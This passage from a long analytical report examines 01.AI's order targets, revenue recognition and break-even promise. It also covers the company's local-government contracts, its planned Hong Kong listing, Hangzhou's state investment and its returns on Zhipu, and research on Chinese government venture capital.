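| 28 July | 格隆汇 | Passed in the first five months |
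| 30 October | 毛, National Business Daily and 金融界 | The target for 2026 |

金融界's commentary came from 格隆汇, which had reported the same sum as already signed three months earlier.

A founder who already had 1.5 billion yuan of contracts would be unlikely to tell his staff that they must win that amount, though both versions could be true if 01.AI had reached the bottom of its range by May and was aiming for the top. The introduction also describes orders as having "doubled" to more than 1.5 billion, but that would be three times the 2025 total. The figure may combine 2025's 500 million with about a billion of new orders, or include deals agreed in outline but not signed.

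In July, Lee told Bloomberg that the value of signed orders had grown three to four times from the previous year, according to 格隆汇. Three to four times 500 million is 1.5 to 2 billion, which matches the target range, so he may have been describing either contracts already signed or orders he expected for the year.

It is safer to read the 1.5 billion yuan figure as a target than as signed orders. Lee himself called it a target, and so did three outlets on the day of the Hangzhou announcement, when 01.AI had good reason to publicize a bigger achievement. It is unconfirmed whether the company had signed orders worth that much by May, or has done so since.

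### How an order becomes revenue

Under international accounting rules, a company records revenue as it delivers what it promised, not when the customer signs the contract. For a custom system, this may happen in stages, or only once the customer has tested and accepted the work. For a subscription, it happens month by month. The customer may pay earlier or much later.

Suppose that a customer signs a contract worth 30 million yuan in October 2026. The supplier will build a system for 12 million and then provide a three-year subscription at 6 million a year. The customer accepts the system in June 2027, and the subscription starts in July. In this invented example, the order and the revenue appear in different years:

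| Year | New orders | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 million yuan | 0 |
| 2027 | 0 | 15 million yuan |
| 2028 | 0 | 6 million yuan |
| 2029 | 0 | 6 million yuan |
| 2030 | 0 | 3 million yuan |

If the customer cancels at the end of 2028, revenue stops at 21 million yuan, but the supplier can still truthfully say that it signed 30 million yuan of orders in 2026. A customer may also keep asking for extra features, which 虎嗅网's essay calls a common problem with government and corporate projects. Unless the customer pays for them, these features raise the supplier's costs without adding revenue.

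### What 1.5 billion yuan of orders might bring in

01.AI's revenue in 2025 was half its order value. At the same ratio, 1.5 billion yuan of orders would bring in 750 million yuan of revenue. According to the essay, which uses the same calculation, revenue would be 700 to 800 million yuan, but much of it would fall in later years.

The ratio is only a rough guide to how much of a typical order 01.AI eventually turns into revenue, because some of the 2025 revenue probably came from contracts signed in 2024. If the company had signed 1.5 billion yuan of new orders by May, it had seven months to deliver some of the work before its financial year ended. Revenue in 2026 could be far below 750 million yuan if it signs much of that sum in the last quarter, with more to come in 2027. In the speech Lee asked for a "considerable" amount of recognised revenue in 2026 but set no figure.

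Subscriptions further complicate the estimate. According to the essay, nearly half of the 1.5 billion yuan is annual recurring revenue (ARR), the amount subscriptions bring in each year. Taken literally, this would mean customers had agreed to pay 01.AI some 700 million yuan a year, almost three times its 2025 revenue. More likely, the figure is the total value of multi-year subscriptions. Spread over three years, 700 million yuan would be about 230 million a year.

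Even that would be a strength, because most Chinese companies selling AI to businesses still depend on one-off projects, according to the essay. Lee told employees that growth was coming from subscriptions with high margins and frequent renewals, but he didn't say how many customers had renewed.

It is also unclear how a staff of about 240 would deliver so much work. Revenue of 750 million yuan would be about 3.1 million per employee, compared with roughly 1 million in 2025 if headcount was the same. 01.AI could manage this if its large contracts include a lot of hardware or subcontracted work. But margins on such sales are usually lower, so revenue could triple without profit rising nearly as much.

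### The investment beside a year's revenue and wages

The Hangzhou investment, somewhere between 200 million and 900 million yuan, is 0.8 to 3.6 times 01.AI's 2025 revenue. 虎嗅网's essay cites industry estimates that a team like 01.AI's costs 200 million to 300 million yuan a year. If no customer paid anything, the investment would cover wages for between eight months and four and a half years.

By the same estimate, wages alone would have used up most or all of 01.AI's 2025 revenue. The wage bill may have been lower, since Lee said 80 of the 200-odd people listening to his speech were newcomers. The company also pays for computing to adapt and run models, although Lee says spending fell sharply in the year to July 2026.

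### The promise to break even

Lee promised that 01.AI would break even in one quarter of 2027. The essay and 二毛 give the year as 2026, but in the printed speech he said "next year". 聯合新聞網's *李開復旗下 零一萬物拚2027年上市* also gives 2027, and in July Lee again expected profit the following year.

In the same speech, Lee said the company had already built a business that could fund itself. That is hard to reconcile with a first break-even quarter in 2027, unless customers are paying well in advance.

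A company with a few large contracts can easily make a profit in a single quarter. By the essay's estimate, 01.AI's wages come to 50 million to 75 million yuan a quarter. The company has a contract worth more than 150 million yuan with a development zone in Neijiang. If it could record all of that revenue in one quarter, the contract would cover that quarter's wages at least twice over, but the company could return to a loss in the next quarter.

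Breaking even over a full year would be better evidence. If staff cost 300 million yuan and hardware, computing and other expenses took 40% of revenue (a share invented for this example), 01.AI would need revenue of 500 million yuan to break even, twice its 2025 total. At 750 million it would make a profit of 150 million, and at 400 million it would lose 60 million. Lee's promise therefore looks achievable if the company meets its order target and delivers on time, but delays in a few projects could easily stop him from keeping it.

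According to the essay, the profit Lee refers to is probably an adjusted figure that leaves out the cost of share options given to employees. Accounting rules treat options as an expense even though the company pays no cash for them. In the speech, Lee announced 20 million new options for 2026 and a much larger grant before the listing. 01.AI could therefore announce an adjusted profit for a quarter in which its official accounts showed a loss.

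### The contract with Neijiang

Lee told 宋思杭 that the local governments of Neijiang and Wuhan were both trying to carry out the national "AI+" policy, which promotes AI throughout the economy. 01.AI supplies a platform for building AI agents, installs it on the client's own servers, and then helps spread the technology among local state-owned and private companies.

In Neijiang, the customer is the city's High-Tech Zone, a government-run development area. 01.AI puts the contract at more than 150 million yuan and says it will build an AI hub for "new quality productive forces", the Communist Party's term for growth based on advanced technology. The company appears to have announced the contract by early June 2026. The contract equals at least 30% of the orders 01.AI signed in 2025, or a tenth of the 1.5 billion yuan target.

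The clearest result so far is the base that opened on 25 November, months after 01.AI held an unveiling ceremony for it that Lee attended. It opened at a conference named after Neijiang's nickname, "Sweet City", where 01.AI also presented a set of AI tools for the city, 财经网 reported. Cover News, a Sichuan outlet, had published the news a day earlier under the same headline, so both reports are probably based on information from the organisers.

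The opening is good evidence that the partnership is still active, but much weaker evidence that 01.AI has earned the 150 million yuan, which depends on how much of the work the zone has accepted. The benefit to Neijiang depends on how many local companies use the platform. Neither report's summary of the event gives these figures.

### The project in Wuhan

In Wuhan, 01.AI agreed with the Qiaokou district government to build the "Hanjiangwan Digital Intelligence City". Hanjiangwan is a former industrial area that the district is redeveloping for digital and cultural businesses. People's Daily Online's *Former industrial base transforms into digital cultural innovation hub in Wuhan* describes a machinery works that is becoming a film and television park, and an old factory that now houses recording studios. The music company there, Hikoon, holds about 12% of China's music copyright market.

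These businesses have little in common with Linping's machinery makers, so success in Wuhan would be limited evidence about Hangzhou. It is also unclear what 01.AI has delivered in Wuhan. 智东西 lists Hanjiangwan as one of the company's existing base projects, but the People's Daily article, which covers the area's new tenants in some detail, doesn't mention 01.AI. The value of the agreement isn't known either, though Lee named the project when explaining how 01.AI wins large contracts.

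More local governments may become customers. Since July, officials from Suzhou, Bozhou, Nanchang, Zhangjiajie and Huizhou have met Lee or visited the company, according to 01.AI. The company set up its Huizhou subsidiary a few months after officials from the city's Huiyang district came to discuss AI for manufacturing, though the visit may not have been the reason. Most such visits probably don't lead to an order.

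### When a government both invests and buys

A government that owns shares in a company has a reason to buy from it even when the product isn't the best available. Suppose that a district owns 5% of a company that investors value at ten times its annual revenue. The district buys software from the company for 20 million yuan. If investors treat the sale as ordinary revenue, the company's value rises by 200 million and the district's stake by 10 million. On paper, the district has got half its money back, whether or not anyone uses the software. (The figures are invented.)

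When a local government buys from a company it has invested in, taxpayers may pay too much and rival suppliers may lose a contract they deserved. Later investors may mistake the purchase for independent demand. Officials who backed the investment may also be slow to reject poor work, since a failed project would make their decision look like a mistake.

The company's accounts may not make the problem obvious. Accounting rules require a company to disclose separately its dealings with shareholders who have significant influence, which accountants normally presume when a shareholder holds at least 20% of the votes. The rule might not cover a government that holds a few per cent.

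There are also good reasons for a shareholder to be an early customer. The shareholder knows the company well, and a young supplier needs someone to try its product first. The usual safeguard is to have different people make the investment and purchasing decisions and to let other suppliers compete.

Lee sells directly to the people in charge, which makes that safeguard more important. He told 宋思杭 that by the time a customer invites bids, it is often too late. A private company's chief executive can simply choose a supplier, but public buyers in China normally have to invite competing bids for large purchases. A supplier that has already helped a city's leaders define the project has an advantage over the other bidders.

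No source reports a purchase from 01.AI by the Hangzhou or Linping government. Hangzhou Daily's account of the headquarters project doesn't mention one, and in the announcement Hangzhou promises 01.AI access to local businesses but doesn't promise government orders. The conflict of interest is therefore a future risk.

Public money could still add to 01.AI's revenue indirectly, through Linping's vouchers for AI trials. If manufacturers can spend these on 01.AI's software, the district will pay part of the bill without being the customer. To interpret the company's future results, readers would need to know how much of its revenue in Linping came from subsidised trials rather than customers paying full price.

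The Neijiang government is a customer of 01.AI but not a reported shareholder. Nanchang may be considering both roles. A state-owned investment group from the city joined officials from its Honggutan district when they visited 01.AI to discuss AI for businesses.

### A few large customers

虎嗅网's essay argues that 01.AI's orders come mostly from a handful of governments and large companies, so trouble with any one of them could make its results swing sharply. The essay doesn't name the customers or give their shares of orders, but the company's strategy supports the argument, because Lee pursues contracts worth around 100 million yuan or more and avoids small ones. At that size, 15 contracts would meet the 1.5 billion yuan target.

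01.AI also rewards its staff for large deals. In the speech, Lee announced a bonus pool, starting at 1 million yuan with no upper limit, for projects including the largest contract and the one with the highest gross margin. The margin bonus should discourage employees from accepting low margins to win large contracts, but neither bonus encourages them to find many smaller customers.

二毛 also cites CloudWalk, a Chinese AI company of SenseTime's generation that is closer to 01.AI in size. CloudWalk lost 696 million yuan in 2024 on revenue of 398 million. But its losses, like SenseTime's, are a weak comparison for 01.AI, which no longer trains large models.

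01.AI's best argument that it could withstand a spending cut by Chinese local governments is that about half of its business is abroad. Lee gave this figure to Bloomberg in July, but outlets have reported it differently. The Next Web referred to half of the company's "business", Semafor wrote that international clients made up half of it, and the Taiwanese site ETtoday wrote that half of its business revenue came from outside China. The difference matters because half of revenue would be about 125 million yuan at the 2025 level, while half of orders could be a much larger sum that 01.AI has barely begun to earn.

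If half of a 1.5 billion yuan order book were foreign, the Neijiang contract alone would make up at least a fifth of the Chinese half. Selling abroad does not necessarily make 01.AI less dependent on governments, since its best-known foreign customer is the Kazakh state. The company also reports customers elsewhere in Asia, in Europe and in South America. If many of them are private businesses of similar size, the critics' worry is much less serious.

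Lee told 宋思杭 that the Chinese market was definitely harder to break into than markets abroad. He thinks business software will take off in China only when companies learn to pay for results instead of simply choosing the lowest bid.

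## How the state investors could get their money back

As shareholders, Hangzhou and Linping have no fixed repayment date and have to find a buyer. They could sell their shares on a stock exchange once 01.AI lists, or privately to another investor. If their contract allows it, they could also make the company or its founder buy the shares back. Dividends are unlikely to matter for years because 01.AI does not yet make a profit.

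### The plan to list in Hong Kong

In July 2026 Lee told Bloomberg that 01.AI was aiming to list in Hong Kong in 2027. The Standard reported that he named no investors or target amount for the funding round planned before the listing.

No source confirms that the Hangzhou money is that round or part of it. National Business Daily calls it only "this round of financing". If 01.AI lists without raising more money first, Hangzhou's investment will have been the last private round.

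Lee's date fits Hong Kong's listing rules, which normally require three full financial years of accounts, as 2026 will be 01.AI's third. Zhipu took just over six months from its first application, on 30 June 2025, to its first day of trading. If 01.AI applied in spring 2027 and took as long, it would list towards the end of the year, so a delay of a few months could push the listing into 2028.

If 01.AI went public, it would also compete for investors with larger and better-known Chinese AI companies. Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek were all preparing to list, according to 聯合新聞網, and Moonshot hoped for a valuation of $30 billion, according to The Next Web.

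### Why 01.AI is undoing its offshore structure

In January 2024 the technology site 站长之家 reported, citing company records, that a Hong Kong company owned all of 01.AI's Beijing company, which had just raised its registered capital from 100 million to 250 million yuan. Mainland records do not show who owned the Hong Kong company. Such a company usually belongs to a parent registered somewhere like the Cayman Islands, and the founder and outside investors hold their shares in that parent. Chinese start-ups have long used this structure to raise dollars and list abroad.

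To undo the structure, 01.AI has to put a mainland company at the top of the group. This normally involves several steps:

- The founder and investors exchange their offshore shares for shares in the mainland company, or sell out.
- The Hong Kong company gives up its 100% holding.
- Employees receive new options or shares to replace their offshore ones. At Zhipu, employees hold their interests through two mainland partnerships.
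- The mainland company becomes a joint-stock company, the legal form that can sell shares to the public. Zhipu did this in March 2025, three months before it applied to list.

The share exchange can create tax bills, and any investor with a veto can hold out for better terms. 01.AI has not said how much progress it has made.

Lee called the unwinding a precondition for a smooth overseas listing, 張 reported for the Hong Kong site HK01 in *AI六小虎｜李開復創立零一萬物擬明年來IPO 冀進行上市融資*. Moonshot dismantled its own offshore structure in May 2026 for the same purpose. China's rules on overseas listings cover both "direct" listings by a mainland company and "indirect" ones through an offshore parent, so they do not formally ban the offshore structure. But the willingness of two companies to take on this much work suggests that regulators now prefer direct listings.

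Foreign ownership may be another reason. Mainland rules generally treat a Hong Kong owner as a foreign investor, and foreign investors can own no more than half of a company that provides certain internet services. The limit probably matters less to 01.AI now, because it stopped selling model access to the public in August.

Investors holding yuan have their own reasons to prefer a mainland company. China restricts converting yuan to invest abroad, so a Linping fund that wanted shares in a Cayman company would have to get approval from the foreign exchange authorities or register with them. The fund can buy shares in a mainland company with the yuan it already has. The Chinese company registry then lists the fund as a shareholder, and Chinese courts can enforce its rights.

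If 01.AI needs a new parent company anyway, it could move its legal headquarters to Linping by registering the parent there. Nobody has reported that it plans to.

### Listing without a profit

Technology companies that cannot meet Hong Kong's ordinary financial tests can list under Chapter 18C of its listing rules, as Zhipu did. Applicants need an operating history, continuing spending on research, backing from professional investors and a credible path to commercial success, 陳 reported for the Taiwanese site ETtoday.

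When the exchange introduced the route in 2023, it required companies that already had substantial sales to have revenue of at least HK$250 million in their latest year and a market value of at least HK$6 billion. In 2024 it temporarily lowered the market value requirement to HK$4 billion. 01.AI had revenue of 250 million yuan (about HK$290 million) in 2025 and was valued at $1 billion (about HK$7.8 billion) in 2023. On these figures it would meet both requirements, though only narrowly on revenue.

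The condition about professional investors could be harder to meet. Zhipu relied on the investment firm Legend Capital and on Meituan, which had both invested at least 12 months before Zhipu applied. Each held more than 3% of the company, and together they held more than 10%. Hangzhou and Linping signed their agreement at the end of October 2026, so they could not count toward the condition in an application made before late October 2027. 01.AI will probably need earlier backers such as Alibaba, whose stake is not public.

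Giving up model training cut 01.AI's costs, but it also cut the spending that most obviously counts toward the research condition. Work on its software platform should still count.

01.AI could list in Hong Kong more easily if its sales grow fast enough. Under one of the exchange's ordinary tests, a company needs no profit if it has annual revenue of at least HK$500 million and a market value of at least HK$4 billion. The revenue threshold is about 430 million yuan, so 01.AI's revenue would have to grow by roughly 70% in 2026.

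Whichever route it takes, 01.AI must also file its plans with the China Securities Regulatory Commission. A company that skips the filing faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, and the managers responsible can face fines too.

### The wait after a listing

Chinese law bars anyone who held shares in a mainland company before its listing from selling them until 12 months after the listing. If 01.AI lists at the end of 2027, Hangzhou and Linping can sell at the end of 2028 at the earliest, more than two years after they signed.

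Even then, some of their shares might not be tradable. A mainland company that lists in Hong Kong can leave part of its existing stock as "unlisted shares", which nobody can sell on the exchange. The company has to file with the securities regulator to convert them into H shares, which trade in Hong Kong. The holders of unlisted shares agree among themselves how many to submit for conversion.

### Selling to another investor

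The state investors could sell their shares privately before the listing, perhaps to a fund that wants to invest by then. A private buyer usually expects a discount because it takes on the risk that the listing never happens. The state investors could also sell if a larger company bought 01.AI.

Zhipu's prospectus shows how large the discount can be. In August 2025, five months before the listing, several early investors sold some or all of their shares. Most of the sales were at about 48 yuan a share (adjusted for a later share split), 20% below the 60.52 yuan paid in the latest funding round. One seller, the venture fund Hangzhou Guanghe, still doubled its money on the shares it sold, which it had bought in 2023. But the offer price in January was equivalent to about 105 yuan, so the sellers gave up more than half of what their shares would have been worth on paper at the listing.

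A government seller has less freedom than a private fund. State-owned companies in China generally need an independent valuation before they sell a stake, and they often have to offer it publicly. These rules protect taxpayers by making it harder to sell the stake to a friend for less than it is worth, but they also make it difficult to sell quickly.

### Redemption rights

A redemption right lets an investor make the company or its founder buy back the investor's shares if the company misses a target, such as a listing date. Suppose that state-backed investors pay 500 million yuan for 5% of a company. Their contract says that if the company has not listed within five years, they can demand their money back with 8% simple interest. The interest is 40 million yuan a year, or 200 million over five years, so they can claim 700 million. (Compound interest would make it about 735 million.)

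The value of this right depends on what happens to the company:

| After five years | Value of the 5% stake | What the investors would do |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, worth 20 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan | Keep or sell the shares; the right has ended |
| Not listed, worth 20 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan | Probably keep the shares |
| Not listed, worth 4 billion yuan | 200 million yuan | Claim 700 million |
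| Not listed, nearly bankrupt | Almost nothing | Claim 700 million, and probably recover little |

The weakness of the arrangement, shown in the last row, is that investors need the right most when the company is least able to pay. A claim of 700 million yuan would be 2.8 times 01.AI's 2025 revenue. Chinese courts also generally refuse to make a company buy back its own shares until it has formally reduced its capital, a procedure that protects its creditors. Investors therefore often ask for a personal promise from the founder as well, which can ruin the founder if the company fails.

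A return that the company owes a government fund whatever happens could also count as the kind of disguised loan that the 2026 central rules forbid. A right that applies only if the company misses its listing date is easier to defend.

Neither 01.AI nor the two governments have disclosed whether Hangzhou and Linping have a redemption right. It would be normal for them to have asked for one, and Shangcheng's draft rules allow for a buyback.

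If such a right exists, it will probably lapse before the listing. Zhipu's investors had redemption rights, along with the right to nominate directors, priority in a liquidation and protection against later share sales at a lower price. On 27 June 2025 they agreed that the redemption rights would end just before Zhipu applied to the exchange. Those rights would return if Zhipu withdrew its application, if regulators or the exchange rejected it, or if Zhipu failed to list within 12 months. The other special rights ended when Zhipu listed.

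Without these terms, ordinary buyers of the new shares would own part of a company that might suddenly have to pay cash to earlier investors. With them, Hangzhou and Linping would lose their protection if 01.AI listed successfully, however badly the shares did afterwards.

### What Hangzhou has made on Zhipu

Hangzhou's state investors first bought into a major developer of large models in Zhipu's March 2025 round, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures Over US$ 138 Million in Strategic Funding*. Shangcheng Capital took part alongside the city's own investment group, The Standard reported. The purchase carried some risk because the United States had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist two months earlier.

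Zhipu's prospectus gives the details that are missing for 01.AI. The second investor in the table, Shangcheng Linghang, appears from its name to be Shangcheng Capital's investment vehicle.

| Investor | Paid | Shares | Stake before listing | Stake after listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou City Investment Industry Fund | 350 million yuan | 5,783,470 | 1.44% | 1.31% |
| Shangcheng Linghang | 100 million yuan | 1,652,420 | 0.41% | 0.38% |

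Both paid 60.52 yuan a share, which valued Zhipu at 24.4 billion yuan, including all the money it raised at that price. The stakes shrank at the listing because Zhipu issued new shares to the public.

Zhipu listed on 8 January 2026. The shares rose 13% on the first day to HK$131.50, which valued the company at about HK$57.9 billion, China Daily (2026) reported. On 13 July Zhipu completed a sale of 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, raising about HK$31.4 billion, according to Lei Diwang's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026). Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised Zhipu on the sale, gives the same total.

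The next table shows the combined value of the two Hangzhou holdings. The January prices are converted at 0.907 yuan per Hong Kong dollar, the rate implied by the prospectus, and the July price at roughly 0.86.

| Date | Price per share | Value of both holdings | Multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, 2025 | 60.52 yuan | 450 million yuan | 1 |
| Offer price, January 2026 | HK$116.20 | About 780 million yuan | 1.7 |
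| First day of trading, 8 January 2026 | HK$131.50 | About 890 million yuan | 2 |
| Sale of new shares, 13 July 2026 | HK$1,588 | About 10.2 billion yuan | 23 |

At the July price, the two investors had a paper gain of about 9.7 billion yuan in less than a year and a half. But the price can fall quickly. On 20 July The Standard wrote that the shares had risen "over 6 times" since the start of the year. Depending on how the newspaper counted, that put the price at roughly HK$700 to HK$1,050, well below its level a week earlier. At that price, the holdings would still have been worth 10 to 15 times what they cost.

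The lock-up runs until January 2027, so neither investor could have sold on the exchange by early December 2026. At the listing, only 30% of the city fund's shares and 80% of Shangcheng Linghang's became H shares, about 41% of their combined holding. The rest cannot be sold there until it is also converted. Zhipu's planned second listing, in Shanghai, might give them another place to sell.

Local governments sometimes celebrate a listing before their funds can sell any shares. When Zhipu listed, the Nantong government's *Baoyue Lake FoF celebrates IPO milestone* (2026) said that a state-backed fund in Nantong, a city near Shanghai, was entering "a new phase of investment returns". The fund probably bought in before the listing, in which case it would have to wait a year to sell.

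Hangzhou's gain on Zhipu may have made it easier for the city to approve an investment in 01.AI. At Zhipu's July price, the city fund's paper profit alone was more than eight times the maximum 01.AI could have received. Linping district has no known share in that profit, so a loss on 01.AI would hurt the district more than the city.

Zhipu also kept its headquarters in Beijing. It set up a company in Hangzhou and later joined the venture fund in Shangcheng, but the city's investors made their gain without persuading it to move. Hangzhou could get a financial return from 01.AI without the local benefit, or the reverse.

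### Why investors may value 01.AI differently

Zhipu is a poor guide to what 01.AI will be worth. Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan in 2025 and an adjusted loss of 3.18 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global (2026). At HK$1,588 a share, the company was valued at about 880 times that revenue. Investors were clearly paying for what they thought its models might earn later.

In a March 2026 filing, Zhipu (formally Knowledge Atlas) defined commercial value as the highest level of intelligence its models reach multiplied by the number of tokens customers use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. 01.AI does badly on both measures because it adapts other companies' models, including Zhipu's, and no longer sells access to models to the general public.

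金融界 argues that stock market investors now judge AI companies by their income from business customers, which would favour 01.AI. Its example is Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, which has applied to list. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and a private valuation approaching $1 trillion. More than 70% of its core revenue came from businesses paying at least $100,000 a year. But Anthropic sells those businesses its own frontier models, so its valuation is weak evidence of how investors would value a company that installs other companies' models.

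01.AI has the advantage of spending far less than a model developer, so it could make a profit sooner and may not need to keep issuing shares that dilute the state investors' stake. Training models also does not guarantee a rising share price. MiniMax, which listed in the same month as Zhipu, had lost more than 40% by 20 July, according to The Standard.

Investors will probably compare 01.AI with other companies that sell software and custom work to businesses, and look at its profit margins and how many customers come back. If its projects keep needing as many engineers as before, investors may value it more like a consulting firm.

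Suppose again that Hangzhou and Linping pay 500 million yuan for 5% of the company. At the listing, 01.AI issues new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, so their stake falls to 4.5%. To get their 500 million back, they need 01.AI to be worth about 11.1 billion yuan when the lock-up ends. If annual revenue had reached 750 million yuan by then, that would be about 15 times revenue. At ten times revenue, the company would be worth 7.5 billion yuan and their shares about 340 million. They would lose roughly a third of their money even though 01.AI had tripled its 2025 revenue and listed as planned.

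## What studies find about government venture investment

Chinese local governments now routinely make deals like Hangzhou's. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) found in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* that state-backed funds accounted for about 40% of venture capital investments in China by the early 2020s. Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares. Companies that get it from a government tend to grow quickly afterwards, but it is much less clear that the government's money causes the growth.

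### Why the effect is hard to measure

Government officials may invest in companies that were about to grow anyway, a problem economists call selection. They may also give the same companies subsidies, cheap land or public contracts, which would raise sales even if the investment had no effect.

Suppose a city buys shares in ten software companies, and their revenue doubles in three years. Contracts they had already signed would have raised revenue by 60%, and software purchases by the city's own departments added another 25 percentage points, so the investment itself added 15. Comparing the ten with other local software companies, whose revenue grew by 20% over the same period, would put the investment's effect at 80 points.

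Selection can also make state money look less useful than it is. If a city backs companies that private investors turned down, those companies may grow more slowly than the ones private investors chose, even if the city's money helped them a great deal.

The cleanest test of government investment would be to choose randomly among equally promising companies, but a city has little reason to do that. Researchers instead compare companies that look alike, study a change in the law that cities did not choose, or run experiments on what investors prefer.

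### Which AI companies governments chose

The study closest to 01.AI's case is *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, by Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024). They traced money from 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of other funds to the companies that received it. Between 2000 and 2023, the government funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies. About a fifth of these investments were direct.

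The researchers judged companies by how many AI software products they had made. The table shows the difference from AI companies that received no venture capital, after allowing for the year and province in which each company started.

| Investor | Extra products before investment | Extra products by the end of 2023 | Extra growth in products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government funds | 1.1 | 7.4 | 533 percentage points |
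| Private funds | 3.1 | 17.6 | 414 percentage points |

Governments chose companies with weaker records than those private investors chose, and the government-backed companies then grew faster in percentage terms, partly because they started from a smaller base. A company that goes from one product to six grows by 500%, while one that goes from three to 15 grows by 400% but adds more than twice as many products.

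Beraja and colleagues argue that the growth of state-funded companies is hard to reconcile with the view that officials mostly waste money or give it to friends. That seems right, but unfunded companies are easy to outperform. The researchers counted about 1.4 million businesses as AI companies because their registration mentioned terms such as "big data" or "automation", and these businesses had made, on average, less than one product each.

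The researchers also allowed for each company's age and earlier software. This reduces the selection problem but does not remove it, because officials may have known about a large contract or a talented founder that does not appear in the records. Beraja and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say it still needs to be shown that the results justify the money.

Companies with a government investor from their home area had made about 1.7 more products by 2023 than companies whose government investors came from elsewhere. The average was 19.5 products. The two groups looked similar before the investment. The local advantage was almost three times as large among private investors. Local funds may choose better because they know more about nearby companies, or they may be better placed to help them after investing.

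The preprint *Governmental Venture Capital and Startup AI Innovation* covers start-ups outside the core AI industry that received venture capital between 2010 and 2019. Those with government investors produced significantly more AI patents than those with private investors. The researchers matched similar start-ups and compared how their patenting changed after the investment.

As a further check, they used the number of government funds in each region as an "instrument", which assumes that this number affects a start-up's patents only by changing its chance of getting state money. That assumption is doubtful, because regions with many government funds probably also offer more AI subsidies.

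### Whether private investors followed

Many AI companies received both government and private money. Among those founded after 2010, the government invested first in about 71% of cases, according to Beraja and colleagues. On its own, this figure proves little because it leaves out companies that never received private money.

A better test starts with companies that had government money but no private money yet. About 53% of them later attracted a private investor. Companies that received direct investment from their home government were 21 percentage points more likely to do so than those that received money from a government elsewhere only through another fund. The difference was 23 points for companies with few software products and 14 points for those with more.

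Beraja and colleagues interpret this as a signal. When a government picks a company by name, private investors learn that officials approve of it, which matters most when investors know little else about the company. But governments may also invest directly in the companies that private investors were most likely to want anyway.

China amended its Budget Law in 2014, which made it harder for cities to subsidize companies. Cities that had relied most on subsidies had to change most, so Cheng and colleagues used records of 415,662 investments to compare them with less dependent cities before and after the reform.

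A city with 1% higher subsidies before the reform made 0.38% more government venture investments after it, and private venture investments there rose by 0.35%. No city chose the reform, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison of hand-picked companies. But the same law cut subsidies, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the new investments from that of the lost subsidies.

Government investment may also affect lenders. *Government Venture Capital* (2026), a summary of research on the customers of a large Chinese bank, reports that companies with government venture money borrowed and invested more, while those with private venture money did not. Banks may assume that a government will rescue a company it partly owns, which would make loans easier to get without improving the company.

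State investors also appear to be more patient. According to a presentation by Gong, government funds kept investing more steadily than independent ones when the US-China trade war began, partly because they paid less attention to how easily they could sell their shares.

### The effect on the rest of a city

Isabelle Zhang, a legal researcher at the University of Virginia, compared 280 Chinese cities over 20 years, before and after they set up government venture programmes. She compared cities because a study of funded companies cannot show what happened to everyone else. She reports her findings in *The hidden tradeoff in public venture capital*, an article published by ECGI, a network of corporate governance researchers.

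Early-stage venture investment rose after a city started a programme, but people founded fewer companies overall. They founded more in the industries that the government favoured and fewer in the others. In 22 interviews with investors, advisers and lawyers, Zhang heard that private funds shift their money towards official priorities to get later funding and smoother approvals.

Cheng and colleagues also found fewer new companies in the cities that the reform affected most, though the new companies had more capital. The two studies have different results on innovation. Zhang found fewer invention patents, which examiners review closely, and more design patents, which they do not. Cheng and colleagues found more patents granted and more citations to them, but only the rise in citations remained after they allowed for different trends in each province.

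The findings may conflict because the research questions differ. Zhang compares cities with a venture programme to cities without one, while Cheng and colleagues examine what happened when cities had to move away from subsidies. Equity investment could be better than subsidies and still do some harm to industries outside the government's plans.

### What fund managers think of government money

Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) avoided the selection problem another way in *Investing with the Government*, an experiment with 688 managers of Chinese venture and private equity funds in late 2019. Each manager rated 20 invented profiles of possible limited partners on a scale of one to ten. The researchers randomly varied features such as size, location and government ties, so selection could not explain a difference in ratings.

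The managers had a reason to answer honestly. Zero2IPO, a data company that ran the survey with the researchers, promised to use the ratings to introduce them to real investors.

Government ties lowered a profile's rating by 0.11 points from an average of 6.4. This is a small difference, but Colonnelli and colleagues estimate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of possible investment to avoid such ties. The effect depended on the government:

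| Investor's ties | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Central government | −0.33 |
| Provincial government | −0.11 |
| Local government | No clear effect (+0.11, within the margin of error) |

Only private managers felt the dislike, and the most successful felt it most strongly. In a second survey, in 2021, managers named interference in investment decisions as the main drawback of government investors and help from local government as the main benefit. This may explain why the dislike did not extend to local governments, which can offer permits and tax breaks that a distant ministry cannot.

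In a parallel experiment, 312 limited partners, unlike the managers, preferred funds that already had government investors. They rated such funds 0.65 points higher, a larger increase than for any other feature. Government money can thus attract other investors even when the manager would rather not take it.

The study also has some evidence on returns, which most of the others lack. Fund managers that were partly or wholly state-owned reported typical annual returns of about 23%, against 31% for private ones. These figures are less reliable than the experiment's results because managers reported their own returns, often before selling the shares. State-owned managers may also accept lower returns to meet policy goals.

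Colonnelli and colleagues note that their sample leans towards large, successful funds and that the experiment does not measure benefits to society. The experiment tested what fund managers think of their investors, which may differ from what founders think of their shareholders.

Government interference can make it harder for funds to raise money. Han (2020) reported in *Four Things to Know About the State's Role in China's Private Investment* that reinvestment requirements put off many partners. By early 2020, Chinese governments had set up 1,741 investment funds, commonly called "guidance funds", with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan. The funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43% of the target, according to CSET, a centre at Georgetown University.

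### How Hefei made money on NIO

In the best-known success, Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, invested in the electric car maker NIO when it was short of money. On 29 April 2020, NIO (2020) announced that investors led by a city-owned company would put 7 billion yuan into its Chinese business, which would have its headquarters in Hefei.

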